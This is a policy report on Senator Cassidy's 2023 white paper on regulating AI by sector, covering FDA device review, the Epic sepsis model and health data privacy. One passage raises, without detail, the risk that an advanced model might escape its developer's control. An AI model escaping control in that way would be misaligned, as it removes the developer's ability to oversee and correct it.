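# Senator Cassidy's 2023 White Paper on AI in Health, Education and Labor

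## What the paper is and why it wants AI regulated by use

*Exploring Congress' Framework for the Future of AI* is a white paper on artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, schools and workplaces. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican and a physician, published it on 6 September 2023. He mainly recommends that the United States regulate AI by use, through the laws and agencies that already govern each field, which policy writers call sector-specific regulation. Congress would write new laws only where existing ones fail. The paper is an essay followed by a long list of questions, and it contains no bill text. Cassidy gave the public until 22 September to email answers.

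Cassidy wrote the white paper as ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party, on the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (the HELP Committee). A ranking member directs the minority's staff, questions witnesses and can introduce bills like any other senator. The chairman, who in September 2023 was Bernie Sanders of Vermont, decides which hearings the committee holds and which bills it votes on. The Software & Information Industry Association addressed its letter responding to the paper to Cassidy and sent a copy to Sanders (SIIA, 2023).

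The Senate HELP Committee lists 20 subjects that Senate Rule 25 assigns to it, including public health, biomedical research, education, equal employment opportunity, workplace safety, and wages and hours. All three fields in Cassidy's paper thus fall under the committee, which may partly explain why he prefers to regulate AI by use. A senator whose committee covers particular sectors has a reason to want AI regulation divided by sector, and a single federal AI agency would probably have answered to another committee.

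### A crowded September

Other senators had rival plans for AI. *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023), an October survey by the law firm Covington, counted nearly three dozen congressional hearings on AI since January and more than 30 AI bills. In June, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had set out five principles (security, accountability, foundations, explainability and innovation) and planned closed-door "AI Insight Forums" at which executives, unions and civil rights groups would brief senators. The first took place on 13 September, a week after Cassidy released his paper.

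Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Democrat and a Republican who led a Judiciary subcommittee, moved even sooner, announcing their framework on 8 September, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal calls for an independent oversight body to license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a license, developers would have to test models before deployment, manage risks, govern their data and report harmful incidents. Covington's survey counted the framework as one of three comprehensive approaches in Congress, alongside Schumer's principles and a House bill for a 20-member commission. Cassidy's paper was not among the three, and he opposed having a comprehensive regime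 at all.

Cassidy said he wanted feedback to understand AI's effects and how legislation might change the way people build and use it, according to AGD's *Senator Cassidy Releases White Paper and Request for Information On AI* (2023). The request was one of two he issued that week. The other dealt with health data privacy, according to Crowell's *Senate HELP Committee Ranking Member Requests Stakeholder Feedback on AI* (2023).

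The essay is 16 pages long, with 116 footnotes, and is followed by 79 bulleted items: 16 on health care, 33 on education and 30 on labor. Many items contain several questions, and two of those listed under education are about the workplace. The questions range from how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can find expert reviewers to how AI will affect college admissions timelines. Cassidy did not ask whether regulating by use is the right approach. He took that as settled and asked how to carry it out, though several respondents gave their views on it anyway.

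Responses went to a Republican staff mailbox rather than a public docket like those federal agencies keep, so the known responses are the ones respondents posted themselves. Most come from trade and professional associations, but universities also responded. In *AAU Response to Cassidy AI White Paper*, Jester, Boroughs and Davidson (2023) offered, on behalf of the Association of American Universities, to convene campus AI experts. Agreement among the posted letters is weak evidence that all respondents agreed, and even weaker evidence of what patients, students or workers thought.

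### The argument and its premises

Cassidy makes his general case in under two pages. He first claims that AI is a general-purpose technology whose risks depend on its use. The kind of error that is almost harmless in a program that sorts holiday photographs may be fatal in one that reads mammograms.

Cassidy compares AI with software, which has no federal department and, he thinks, should not have one. Regulators oversee software where it runs, such as in a power plant, an airplane or an X-ray machine. He also argues that sweeping rules could entrench today's leading companies and limit the problems that newcomers can use AI to solve. He does not explain how, but presumably large companies can afford compliance more easily than start-ups can. He therefore wants Congress to adapt current law first, and to create new frameworks or modernize existing ones only if current law cannot keep up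 with changes in AI. He also asks Congress to be as mindful of the risks of changing AI regulation as of the risks of AI.

Cassidy claims that a one-size-fits-all approach will fail and will stifle innovation, citing *The Most Important Principle for AI Regulation*, a June 2023 article by Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank. Thierer wants government to regulate what algorithmic systems do, not the data sets, models and code that go into them. He argues that inspecting these inputs treats a new product as guilty until proven innocent and gives officials endless chances to veto it. He also lists agencies that already oversee AI. The FDA reviews medical devices that contain it, the highway safety regulator had Tesla update its driving software in more than 300,000 vehicles in February 2023, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has explained how discrimination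 law covers hiring software. Thierer remarks that the country never had a Federal Computer Commission, and Cassidy makes the same point with his line about a department of software.

Cassidy and Thierer differ somewhat in emphasis, since only Cassidy concedes that medical device law, one of the main existing frameworks, was never designed for AI that evolves. But neither offers much evidence for the general claim. Thierer was writing commentary against that spring's licensing proposals, and Cassidy's warning about incumbents has no footnote.

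The American Hospital Association agreed with Cassidy on the first two points. In its *AHA RFI Response to Congress' Framework for the Future of AI* (2023), it wrote that a sector-specific approach had worked well for software and would let each regulator fit its rules to the risks in its field. It also argued, as Cassidy had not, that uniform rules might be too weak as well as too heavy, because they could miss safety and privacy risks specific to health care. But the association also wrote that AI systems that diagnose patients or recommend treatment may raise problems of accountability, bias and consent that the device framework doesn't address. By Cassidy's own reasoning, such gaps are a reason for Congress to start writing new law.

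AHIP (2023), the association of health insurers, also rejected one-size-fits-all rules. It opposed registration, certification and licensing, arguing that AI is too widespread for anyone to license each use. It asked instead for a "whole of government" approach, meaning that agencies should work together while each regulates particular uses in its own industry. This is close to Cassidy's position, although the phrase sounds like the opposite. AHIP was less consistent on auditing. It suggested once that federal requirements for disclosure and auditing might strike a better balance than licensing, but twice opposed any outside review of the underlying technology. Its resistance is unsurprising, since insurers use AI heavily and would be among the companies under review.

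By contrast, HIMSS (2023), a society of health information professionals with headquarters in Rotterdam and Chicago, urged Congress and the agencies to consider aligning with the European Union's AI Act "where appropriate". The Act is a single law that covers many sectors and sorts AI systems by risk. HIMSS argued that American companies would have to follow it whenever someone used their systems' output in Europe, and that the United States would lose more influence over global standards the longer it waited. SIIA called the Act's requirements onerous and hoped that the United States would offer other countries a lighter model to copy.

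Cassidy does not separate the claim that rules should depend on how people use AI from the claim that those rules should come from existing sector laws. The European AI Act shows that the two are separate, because it largely bases its rules on use but is a new law covering AI in general. SIIA itself complained that the Act presumes a system to be high-risk because of the sector in which people use it. Since a general AI statute can also regulate by use, Cassidy needs his other premises to justify relying on the FDA or the EEOC rather than a new law.

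The premise about incumbents has some indirect support. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised the Blumenthal-Hawley framework as a strong step, according to *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), a case for licensing by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Cassidy's theory would predict that a market leader would welcome licensing, although a company may also back a rule because it thinks the rule is sensible. Whether a rule favors incumbents depends largely on whom it covers. A license for every company that uses AI would burden start-ups, while a duty limited to the few developers of the largest models would mostly burden incumbents. Existing sector law also has entry costs, including for small makers of medical devices.

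### What counts as AI

Cassidy defines AI as computers, or computer-powered machines, "exhibiting human-like intelligent capabilities". He combined two Oxford dictionary definitions with one by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and he acknowledges that experts have no fixed definition. His definition works well enough for general readers, but it would cause trouble as a legal test because a court would have to decide how human-like a capability must be. A formula that ranks applicants for home care by adding up points is nothing like a human mind, but it can still lead to someone being denied that care.

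To avoid that outcome, the National Health Law Program (NHeLP), a legal advocacy group, urged Congress in its comments to consider all technology that makes decisions or helps people make them, whether or not anyone would call it intelligent. On this view, the harm comes from the decision, so a company should not escape scrutiny by using a simpler program.

AHIP warned instead that a broad definition could cover products that follow set rules and cannot learn. It recommended the definition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. NIST describes an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Such systems operate with varying levels of autonomy. This definition omits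 the comparison with human beings, which makes it easier to apply. But it is probably not as narrow as AHIP hoped, because the points formula also has an objective and produces a recommendation, and NIST's wording doesn't require a system to learn.

Under Cassidy's approach, the dispute over how to define AI matters less than it first appears. An employer who screens out older applicants may break the law whether the tool is a spreadsheet or a neural network, so the EEOC need not decide which one counts as AI. Sector law often depends on the act or the product, which is an advantage of relying on it. Once Congress writes a statute about AI as such, however, the definition determines who has to comply.

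### One model, three uses

The software comparison works best for programs built for one purpose, such as the code in an X-ray machine. It works less well for a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains on broad data and other companies build into their own products.

Suppose one such model powers a symptom checker for patients, a tutor for schoolchildren and a tool that ranks job applicants. Suppose also that its training left it bad at handling English written by non-native speakers. The symptom checker misses warning signs in what some patients type, the tutor misreads some pupils' answers, and the hiring tool ranks some applicants too low.

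Under 2023 law, the FDA could review the symptom checker if it met the legal definition of a medical device. No federal agency approves tutoring software before schools use it. Federal law protects pupils' records, but the school or district chooses the tutor. The EEOC could pursue the employer if the tool screened out one national-origin group more than others, even unintentionally. Each remedy applies to one product and the organization that sells or uses it. The hospital, school and employer depend on the developer to retrain the model, but a developer that sells general access and makes no medical, educational or hiring claims may fall outside all three bodies of law.

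The agency on Thierer's list that comes closest to being responsible for the model itself is the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive practices in any industry. It would usually step in after the harm, and it has no general power to make a developer test a model before release. Thierer could reply that this is enough, because courts and agencies correct the bad outcomes and the developer fixes the flaw once its customers complain or sue. That is plausible for a flaw that people notice quickly and can fix. But three separate authorities would each have to discover the same flaw from only a third of the evidence.

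Cassidy raises the matter only once in 79 bullets, under education, where he asks how foundation models not designed with children or the classroom in mind "come into play here". SIIA replied that products built on foundation models should follow the same ethical principles as other educational AI, and that a school should vet an off-the-shelf model such as ChatGPT before using it. This leaves the vetting to the school, which knows the least about how the developer built the model.

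Elsewhere in its letter, SIIA proposed a better idea, a "hub-and-spokes" arrangement in which each agency would decide what oversight its sector needs and a central federal hub would lend experts. In the example, the hub's staff might notice that the FDA and the EEOC were looking at the same defect. But the hub could only advise and would have no authority over the developer, so it would ease the shortage of expertise without closing the gap in jurisdiction. Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing body would close that gap, but it would be the general AI regulator that Cassidy and Thierer wanted to avoid.

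Regulation by use is weakest against the most serious risks, which the white paper does not discuss. Cassidy mentions "mission-critical risks" in passing but never considers whether an advanced model might help someone make a biological weapon or might escape its developer's control. The committee's jurisdiction does not explain the omission, since it includes public health, and Covington's survey describes a bill of that year, from Senators Ed Markey and Ted Budd, that would have had the health department assess such threats from AI. Rules for hospitals, schools and employers would not cover a person who asks a model for help with a pathogen, and the danger comes from what the model can do, whichever product it is in. Waiting for evidence of harm, as Thierer recommends, is also a poor policy when the first harm could be irreversible. He regards such scenarios as hypothetical worst cases,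 and much of the disagreement over licensing is about whether he is right.

One respondent, the policy research firm Mathematica, recommended investing in alignment research with future artificial general intelligence in mind. Such research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Mathematica also favored auditing AI systems in use, managing risks at earlier stages, and having independent third parties conduct assessments.

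### After the white paper

A HELP subcommittee held a hearing on AI in health care in November 2023, while Democrats still ran the committee. In May 2024, after their forums, Schumer and his three partners published a roadmap for AI policy that left the regular committees to draft the laws. This fit Cassidy's view that each field should handle its own AI, at least on procedure. Republicans won control of the Senate in November 2024, and Cassidy became chairman in January 2025, with Sanders as ranking member. This gave Cassidy the power over the agenda that he had lacked in 2023, and the full committee held a hearing on AI on 9 October 2025.

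The White House has since adopted much of Cassidy's approach. Its March 2026 policy framework favors "light-touch" regulation through existing agencies, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). The framework also calls for federal law to broadly override state AI laws, as SIIA had requested in 2023. Cassidy's paper mentions AI laws in Maryland, Illinois and New York City but does not propose overriding them.

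Others in Congress have returned to proposals that regulate the model itself. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would keep advanced AI systems off the market until they met federal safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, followed in 2026. Outside verifiers would check twice a year whether developers of the most advanced models complied with its safety requirements and send the results to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A developer that refused the audits or misled the verifiers could owe up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). NetChoice, a technology industry group, generally supported the effort but objected to the audits.

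The same draft would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains that "development" covers only what a developer does before deployment, so state laws on companion chatbots, for example, would survive. The firm thought that three state laws on developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, might not. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, however, reported that the draft would leave state measures such as Illinois's SB 315 in place. DLA Piper's reading is safer because it quotes the clause itself. State legislators have been willing to regulate both models and their uses. SB 315, which became law in July 2026, sets transparency and accountability rules for the largest models, and California has its own safety disclosure law as well as laws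 on chatbots and deepfake pornography.

Cassidy will not be in the next Senate. The six-year term he won in 2020 expires on 3 January 2027, and The Hill wrote in November 2026 of his time in Congress coming to an end (quoted in Political Wire's *Bill Cassidy Calls for RFK Jr. to Be Fired*, 2026). On election night he congratulated "Senator-elect Letlow" (post reproduced in Votewiser's *Bill Cassidy LA Republican Senator*). Democrats will control the Senate next year, according to News From The States' *US Senate Democrats will decide fate of FDA nominee next Congress* (2026), and Cassidy remains chairman for the short session that ends in mid-December. In October it was unclear who would succeed him as the committee's top Republican, according to Lim's *Republican leadership of Senate health panel in doubt* (2026). His successor will start as ranking member, the position Cassidy held when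 he wrote the paper.

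## How the FDA should review AI that changes after approval

Cassidy thinks the FDA can review drugs that companies discover with AI much as it reviews any other drug. In his white paper, he calls the drug framework "generally well-suited" to AI and notes that more than 100 drug applications in 2021 had AI components. Researchers typically spend up to 26 months testing molecules before clinical trials can begin, and AI can shorten this stage by predicting which molecules are worth testing. The company must still show in trials that the drug is safe and works, and the approved molecule stays the same. AHIP, the insurers' association, agreed that the FDA should keep its usual standards of evidence for such drugs.

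The argument is weaker when AI helps produce the evidence, for instance by analyzing trial results, because its errors could mislead the FDA's reviewers. The 100 applications show that companies were using AI, but not how well the FDA checked it. Cassidy's main worry about drugs is staffing. He wants Congress to help the FDA recruit people who understand computer science and biostatistics. He also wants the agency to use AI to speed up its reviews.

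Cassidy is less confident about devices and thinks Congress may need to make targeted updates so that the framework suits evolving AI. He complains that the FDA examines some medical software closely and other software hardly at all, and that it judges each product at a single point in time.

### Which software the FDA reviews

The FDA can regulate software only if the software meets the legal definition of a device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded from that definition software for hospital administration, healthy living, electronic patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. It also excluded some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians alerts or recommendations about a patient. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules on some low-risk products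 that count as devices. Developers may therefore have trouble telling whether they need the FDA's permission.

If the software is a device, how the FDA reviews it depends on its risk. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. Most AI devices carry moderate risk and reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale (the predicate). By July 2025 the FDA had authorized 1,247 AI devices, 96% of them through 510(k), according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

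The National Center for Health Research (NCHR), a think tank that takes no money from companies whose products it studies, considers this pathway too weak for AI. *NCHR Comments on the Proposed Framework from Ranking Member Cassidy* (2023) pointed to a liver and lung cancer tool that the FDA cleared in 2018 because it resembled imaging software from 20 years earlier. It also cited a study in which more than a third of FDA-cleared AI devices had predicates without any AI. NCHR wanted the law to require predicates that meet the same AI standards, and stronger monitoring after sale.

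NCHR overstated its case when it wrote that the vast majority of AI devices need not prove safety or effectiveness; a 510(k) comparison includes performance testing. But similarity to a much older program without AI is poor evidence that a neural network reads scans accurately. NCHR's evidence on recalls is weaker. It cited a recall rate of about 10% among 755 AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021, but in the same letter it put the total authorized since 1995 at "more than 500". It also reported a similar rate among medical devices in general from 2008 to 2017, which would suggest that companies recall AI devices about as often as other devices.

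NCHR also wanted the FDA to regulate laboratory-developed tests as devices. In 2023 laboratories could sell thousands of these tests, some of them using AI, without showing the FDA that they were accurate.

### From certifying companies to approving changes

The FDA first tried to deal with software that changes by assessing the company instead of the product. Under its precertification pilot, the agency would certify developers with good processes for designing, testing and monitoring software, then review their individual products more lightly. The FDA published its findings in September 2022, and Cassidy cites them as evidence that even the FDA thinks Congress may need to update the device framework.

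A similar idea returned in October 2025, when the radiology AI company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of image-reading software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Makers would have assessed the risks themselves and planned how to monitor their products after sale. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA refused in April 2026, saying that clearing one device does not show that its maker can develop the next one well. The agency had looked at several years of cleared submissions for one type of image-reading software. Reviewers had put each one on hold, partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results, and many came from companies with an earlier authorization. That is good evidence against relying on a company's record, although it covers only one type of product and comes from the agency defending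 its own review. The matter may still be open, since the FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists another Federal Register notice on the exemption, dated 16 September.

The FDA's other idea was to approve changes in advance. It introduced the predetermined change control plan in a 2019 proposed framework, which Cassidy calls guidance, and published an action plan in January 2021. Cassidy praised the action plan but wrote to the FDA the next month asking for more details and a timetable, according to Citeline's *GOP Senator Wants Time Frame And Other Details*. Congress wrote change plans into law in December 2022. Cassidy's paper refers to these plans as "predetermined change protocol plans".

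The FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). The current version dates from August 2025. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found that the 2024 text differed little from the draft, except that it covered AI in general, not just machine learning.

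### Retraining a scan reader

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible cancers on adults' chest scans. The FDA cleared it after tests in which it found 90% of cancers. Hospitals have since bought new scanners, and the company wants to retrain the software on scans from those machines.

Without a change plan, a significant change like this requires a new 510(k) submission. The company has to test the retrained version, show that it is substantially equivalent to a device on the market, and wait for clearance. Meanwhile, hospitals keep using the old version, even if it does badly on the new scanners. The company must repeat this process for each later significant change.

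With a plan, most of this work comes earlier. The company submits the plan together with the original device, and the FDA reviews both. In the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency recommends that a plan have three parts:

- **The planned changes.** The company will retrain the software on adult chest scans from listed types of scanner, without changing what the software is for.
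- **The method for developing, testing and releasing them.** The company will keep its test scans separate from its training scans. The new version must find at least 90 of every 100 cancers on each type of scanner and must not raise more false alarms than the old one.
- **An assessment of their impact.** Retraining might improve results on new scanners but worsen them on old ones, so the company explains how its tests would catch this.

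The company later retrains the software. If the new version finds 93 of every 100 cancers on new scanners and 91 on old ones, with no more false alarms than before, the company can release it without another submission, as long as it meets any labeling or notification requirements in the plan. If the new version finds 95 on new scanners but only 84 on old ones, the company cannot release it under the plan, even if its average is better. If the company wants the software to read children's scans, it needs a new submission because the plan covers only adults.

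The FDA approves the tests in a company's plan but doesn't check the results before the company releases a change, so how well the plan protects patients depends on those tests. NCHR asked what criteria the FDA would use to ensure that changes did not reduce accuracy, and wanted planned changes to be narrow in scope and very limited in frequency. Narrow scope makes sense, because the FDA can hardly judge a test for a change that the company has only vaguely described. A limit on frequency is harder to defend, because it could delay the fix for a known flaw.

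A change plan also doesn't help when the hospital changes but the software does not. HIMSS, the health information society, wanted regulators to distinguish locked models, which give the same output for the same input until someone replaces them, from adaptive models, which change as they take in new data. It also warned that models can "drift" from the results their makers validated, and urged regular revalidation with current data from the places that use them. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) explains that accuracy can fall even if the code stays the same, because patients, scanners and clinical practice change. A locked model therefore needs checking too. HIMSS was unclear about whether this should be a legal requirement. It called revalidation a best practice for the industry, but also asked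 Congress to convene experts to recommend "lawfully required standards".

### The sepsis alert

Cassidy's best-known example of failure involved a locked model. The health records company Epic sells hospitals a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Cassidy writes that the model "only accurately predicted the occurrence of sepsis seven percent of the time". His footnote cites a commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on a 2021 study by Wong and colleagues in the same journal.

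Wong and colleagues examined 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's medical center, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model flagged 843 of these cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, so about 12% of those alerts were correct. The seven percent figure is the share of sepsis cases, 183 of 2,552, in which the model flagged a patient whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time. In these cases, an alert could have added most to the care clinicians were already giving. Cassidy was wrong to present this figure as the model's accuracy, but the model still missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and most of its alerts were false.

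Results at other hospitals varied widely. Researchers often score such a model by how often it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of Epic's first model. That model's coefficients were static, so updates by Epic can't explain the spread.

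In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that trains on local data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested this version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found scores of 0.82 to 0.92. These look better than the first version's scores, although the studies may not be directly comparable. Most alerts were still false, and the researchers advised hospitals to test the model on their own patients. Local training makes the FDA's task harder because two hospitals may run different models under one product name.

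### The dispute over decision support

The FDA issued final guidance in September 2022. Cassidy describes it as a proposal and writes that the FDA was responding to the sepsis findings. But according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, the FDA had published the draft in September 2019, almost two years before the sepsis study, so the study did not start the process. It may have influenced the final version, which exempted much less software than the draft.

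Cassidy also implies that all such algorithms would need FDA review. But under the Cures Act, decision support software is not regulated as a device if it meets four conditions, which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists. The software must not analyze medical images or signals from tests and sensors. It must work with medical information, and must support or make recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

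In 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted these conditions strictly. It expected software to offer a list of options, not a single recommendation, and it excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption. An industry coalition asked the FDA to withdraw the guidance (Al-Faruque, 2023, *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*). AHIP told Cassidy that the guidance stifled innovation and should cover only software that companies offer commercially, which would leave out tools that insurers and hospitals build for themselves. A hospital's own tool may suit its patients better than a vendor's, but a wrong recommendation does the same harm whether the hospital built or bought the software, and Congress's four conditions do not mention sales.

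Cassidy came to share the industry's view. In an April letter published by the Senate HELP Committee (2024), he accused the FDA of ignoring Congress and burdening small practices that develop their own tools. He now called the guidance "final", wrote that the FDA "has failed to raise specific safety concerns", and asked what evidence it had that clinicians trust software too much. But in his own paper, he had described the sepsis model as an example of the risk of relying too heavily on algorithms. He could argue without contradicting himself that one bad model does not justify the FDA's wider reading of the law, but he did not mention the model in the letter.

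The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026. It will now generally not regulate software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. It still treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, although Covington notes that it has not defined "time-critical". A sepsis alert would probably qualify, since sepsis needs prompt treatment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the guidance does not mention AI and that the FDA issued it without first asking for public comment. Cassidy had complained in 2024 that people had no chance to comment on the previous changes. That complaint fits the 2026 revision better, since the FDA had asked for comments on the 2019 draft.

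### What users need to know

Cassidy calls for transparency mainly because patients and clinicians will not adopt tools they do not understand. He also wants a clear way to measure effectiveness, because a model trained on one population may do badly on another.

The American College of Radiology (2023) gave a more practical reason for transparency. Radiologists generally cannot find out whether a company tested its algorithm on patients and scanners like theirs, so they may use it in ways the FDA never reviewed. The college proposed a public database with "nutrition label" summaries of each product's purpose, intended users and test data, including whether the company tested it on children. The database would be fairly cheap and would help hospitals even if Congress left the review process unchanged.

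AHIP agreed that users should know a model's purpose, data sources and basic methods, but did not want companies to have to publish them. It objected to mandatory outside review, saying that there were no standards for it, that nobody was available to do it, and that it could cost too much. Yet in the same letter AHIP wanted "independent, credible organizations" to help evaluate digital therapies, which insurers may have to pay for. The lack of standards is a reason to develop some, and AHIP itself asked for more research on how to measure bias.

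AHIP also defended what it called "good bias", such as using race to track COVID-19 rates and help people get vaccinated, or starting cancer screening at a certain age. These are sensible ways to target care, like inviting only women to cervical screening, but they differ from the problem Cassidy describes. A program that misses more cancers in Black women than in white women is failing some of the patients it is meant to serve. Requiring makers to report error rates by group would expose that failure without banning targeted care. NCHR wanted the law to require such testing and continued monitoring across racial and ethnic groups, while AHIP suggested that companies could choose whether to discuss equity in their FDA submissions.

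The radiologists also wanted monitoring after sale, with the strictest checks on software that works without a clinician. They thought tools that assist an expert would generally need less monitoring, because the expert can overrule the software and report problems. The FDA was more doubtful about relying on the expert in its 2026 reply to Harrison.ai. A radiologist looking at a screening mammogram often cannot tell a correct alert from a false one without a biopsy, and may not know that the software was wrong until it has led to a misdiagnosis.

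Even accurate software may not help patients. NCHR's 2026 comment cites a large study in which radiologists did no better with older mammography software than without it. The College of Radiology worried instead that patients would miss out on useful tools. It asked the FDA and Medicare's administrators to work together on payment, arguing that otherwise well-funded hospitals would buy AI while rural and underserved areas went without. Radiologists would benefit from such payments, but the concern about access is reasonable.

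### The FDA and Congress in 2026

The FDA's list of authorized AI devices had reached 1,614 by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Cassidy reported 115 authorizations for 2021 and 91 for 2022, but he took the second figure from an article published in November 2022, so it doesn't cover the full year.

None of the 1,614 devices uses generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how to review devices that do. The agency suggests testing their competence with benchmarks and then confirming the results in clinical use, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*. This is more like examining a medical student than comparing a device with a predicate, and it may suit software that can answer more questions than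 anyone could test one by one. Comments on the paper were due by 19 October.

The FDA has also followed Cassidy's advice to use AI itself. Under Commissioner Marty Makary, it introduced internal AI tools to shorten scientific reviews, according to *FDA's list of authorized AI-powered medical devices quietly grows* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Congress has done less. The Congressional Research Service's June 2026 account describes no AI amendment to the device framework since the change-plan law of December 2022, which predates Cassidy's paper. In its funding for fiscal year 2026, Congress did order the FDA to report within 90 days on whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices after deployment. The next opportunity to grant them may be the bill renewing the fees that device companies pay the FDA. The agency held a public meeting on the renewal in 2026, and Congress will probably take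 up the bill after Cassidy has left.

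## Patient data, denied care and liability for harm

In his white paper, Cassidy raises but doesn't answer the questions of whose records a developer may use for training, when an insurer may use an algorithm to refuse payment, and who compensates a patient harmed by medical software. The FDA, which decides whether a medical device may go on sale, doesn't settle these questions.

### Whom HIPAA binds

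The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) protects only the health data held by health care providers, health plans, claims clearinghouses and their contractors. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone*, HIPAA protects the prescription list that a pharmacy keeps, but not the same list in an app that finds discount coupons. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined one such app, GoodRx, $1.5 million for sharing users' prescription data with Facebook and Google after promising not to. The FTC would probably have found it harder to punish a company that had made no such promise.

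Developers need large sets of patient data to train medical AI. In his white paper for the Senate HELP Committee, Cassidy explains that they can work with a hospital or a records company, which HIPAA typically covers, or use data from apps, which HIPAA often does not cover. Patients also have a right to copies of their records, and HIPAA no longer protects a copy once a hospital sends it to a patient's phone app.

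More records will probably take this route soon. In November 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a final rule that gives providers 15 days to hand over records, down from 30, and makes transfers to personal health apps free (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). Paula Stannard, who is in charge of enforcing HIPAA, was "convinced" that the rule would improve data sharing and care coordination (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*). She may be right, but the rule also makes it easier to send records to companies that HIPAA does not bind.

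### Matching records to names

Researchers can generally use patient records without HIPAA's restrictions once someone has removed names and other identifying details, but other data may still reveal who the patients are. Suppose a hospital gives a developer a set of these records, including one for a man in his fifties with diabetes who was treated for a rare bone cancer in 2022. A data broker has a file of named customers with their purchases and movements. One man of the right age bought glucose test strips and spent many afternoons that year at a cancer center. Thousands of men have diabetes or visit cancer centers, but he may be the only customer in the file who fits the whole record.

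An investigator with enough time could match patient records to customers by hand. AI can compare millions of each and rank the most likely pairs, even if the two files have no field in common. Cassidy and AHIP both warned that AI could be used to identify patients this way, but neither estimated how often it happens. Cassidy also said that AI can help anonymize data.

### From the privacy letter to a bill

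On 7 September 2023, the day after he published the white paper, Cassidy sent a separate letter on health privacy, with answers due by 28 September (Senate HELP Committee, *Ranking Member Cassidy Seeks Information from Stakeholders*, 2023). He asked whether companies not covered by HIPAA should owe their users a duty of loyalty, whether they should have to delete data on request, and how far patients should be able to opt out of data sets used to develop algorithms.

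AHIP and HIMSS both wanted the law to protect health data regardless of who holds it. AHIP asked for a federal law similar to HIPAA, and equally robust, to cover digital tools outside HIPAA and avoid a patchwork of state rules. Insurers already follow HIPAA, so the new duties would apply mainly to other companies.

HIMSS was less clear about what should be binding. It wanted legislation to make every platform that handles electronic health information responsible for protecting it, and it strongly supported an FTC proposal to make app developers report breaches. But it also recommended voluntary, industry-led standards. These positions are compatible if Congress imposes the duty and industry decides how to meet it. HIMSS did not explain what should happen to a company that ignored the standards.

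The National Health Law Program (NHeLP, 2023), a legal advocacy group, was more concerned about patients who seek abortions, addiction treatment, mental health care or gender-affirming care. These patients may avoid care if they fear that others will see their records.

Cassidy gave his own answers in the Senate HELP Committee's *Strengthening Health Data Privacy for Americans*, a report he released on 21 February 2024. He opposed a major rewrite of HIPAA but wanted "HIPAA-like" protections for records that patients move into apps. He also wanted Congress to consider letting patients opt in or out of research that uses their anonymized data. Unlike NHeLP, he thought HIPAA should treat all health data the same, and he objected to a Biden administration proposal to give reproductive health records extra protection. He criticized the FTC proposal that HIMSS had supported because it might make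 companies answer to two agencies.

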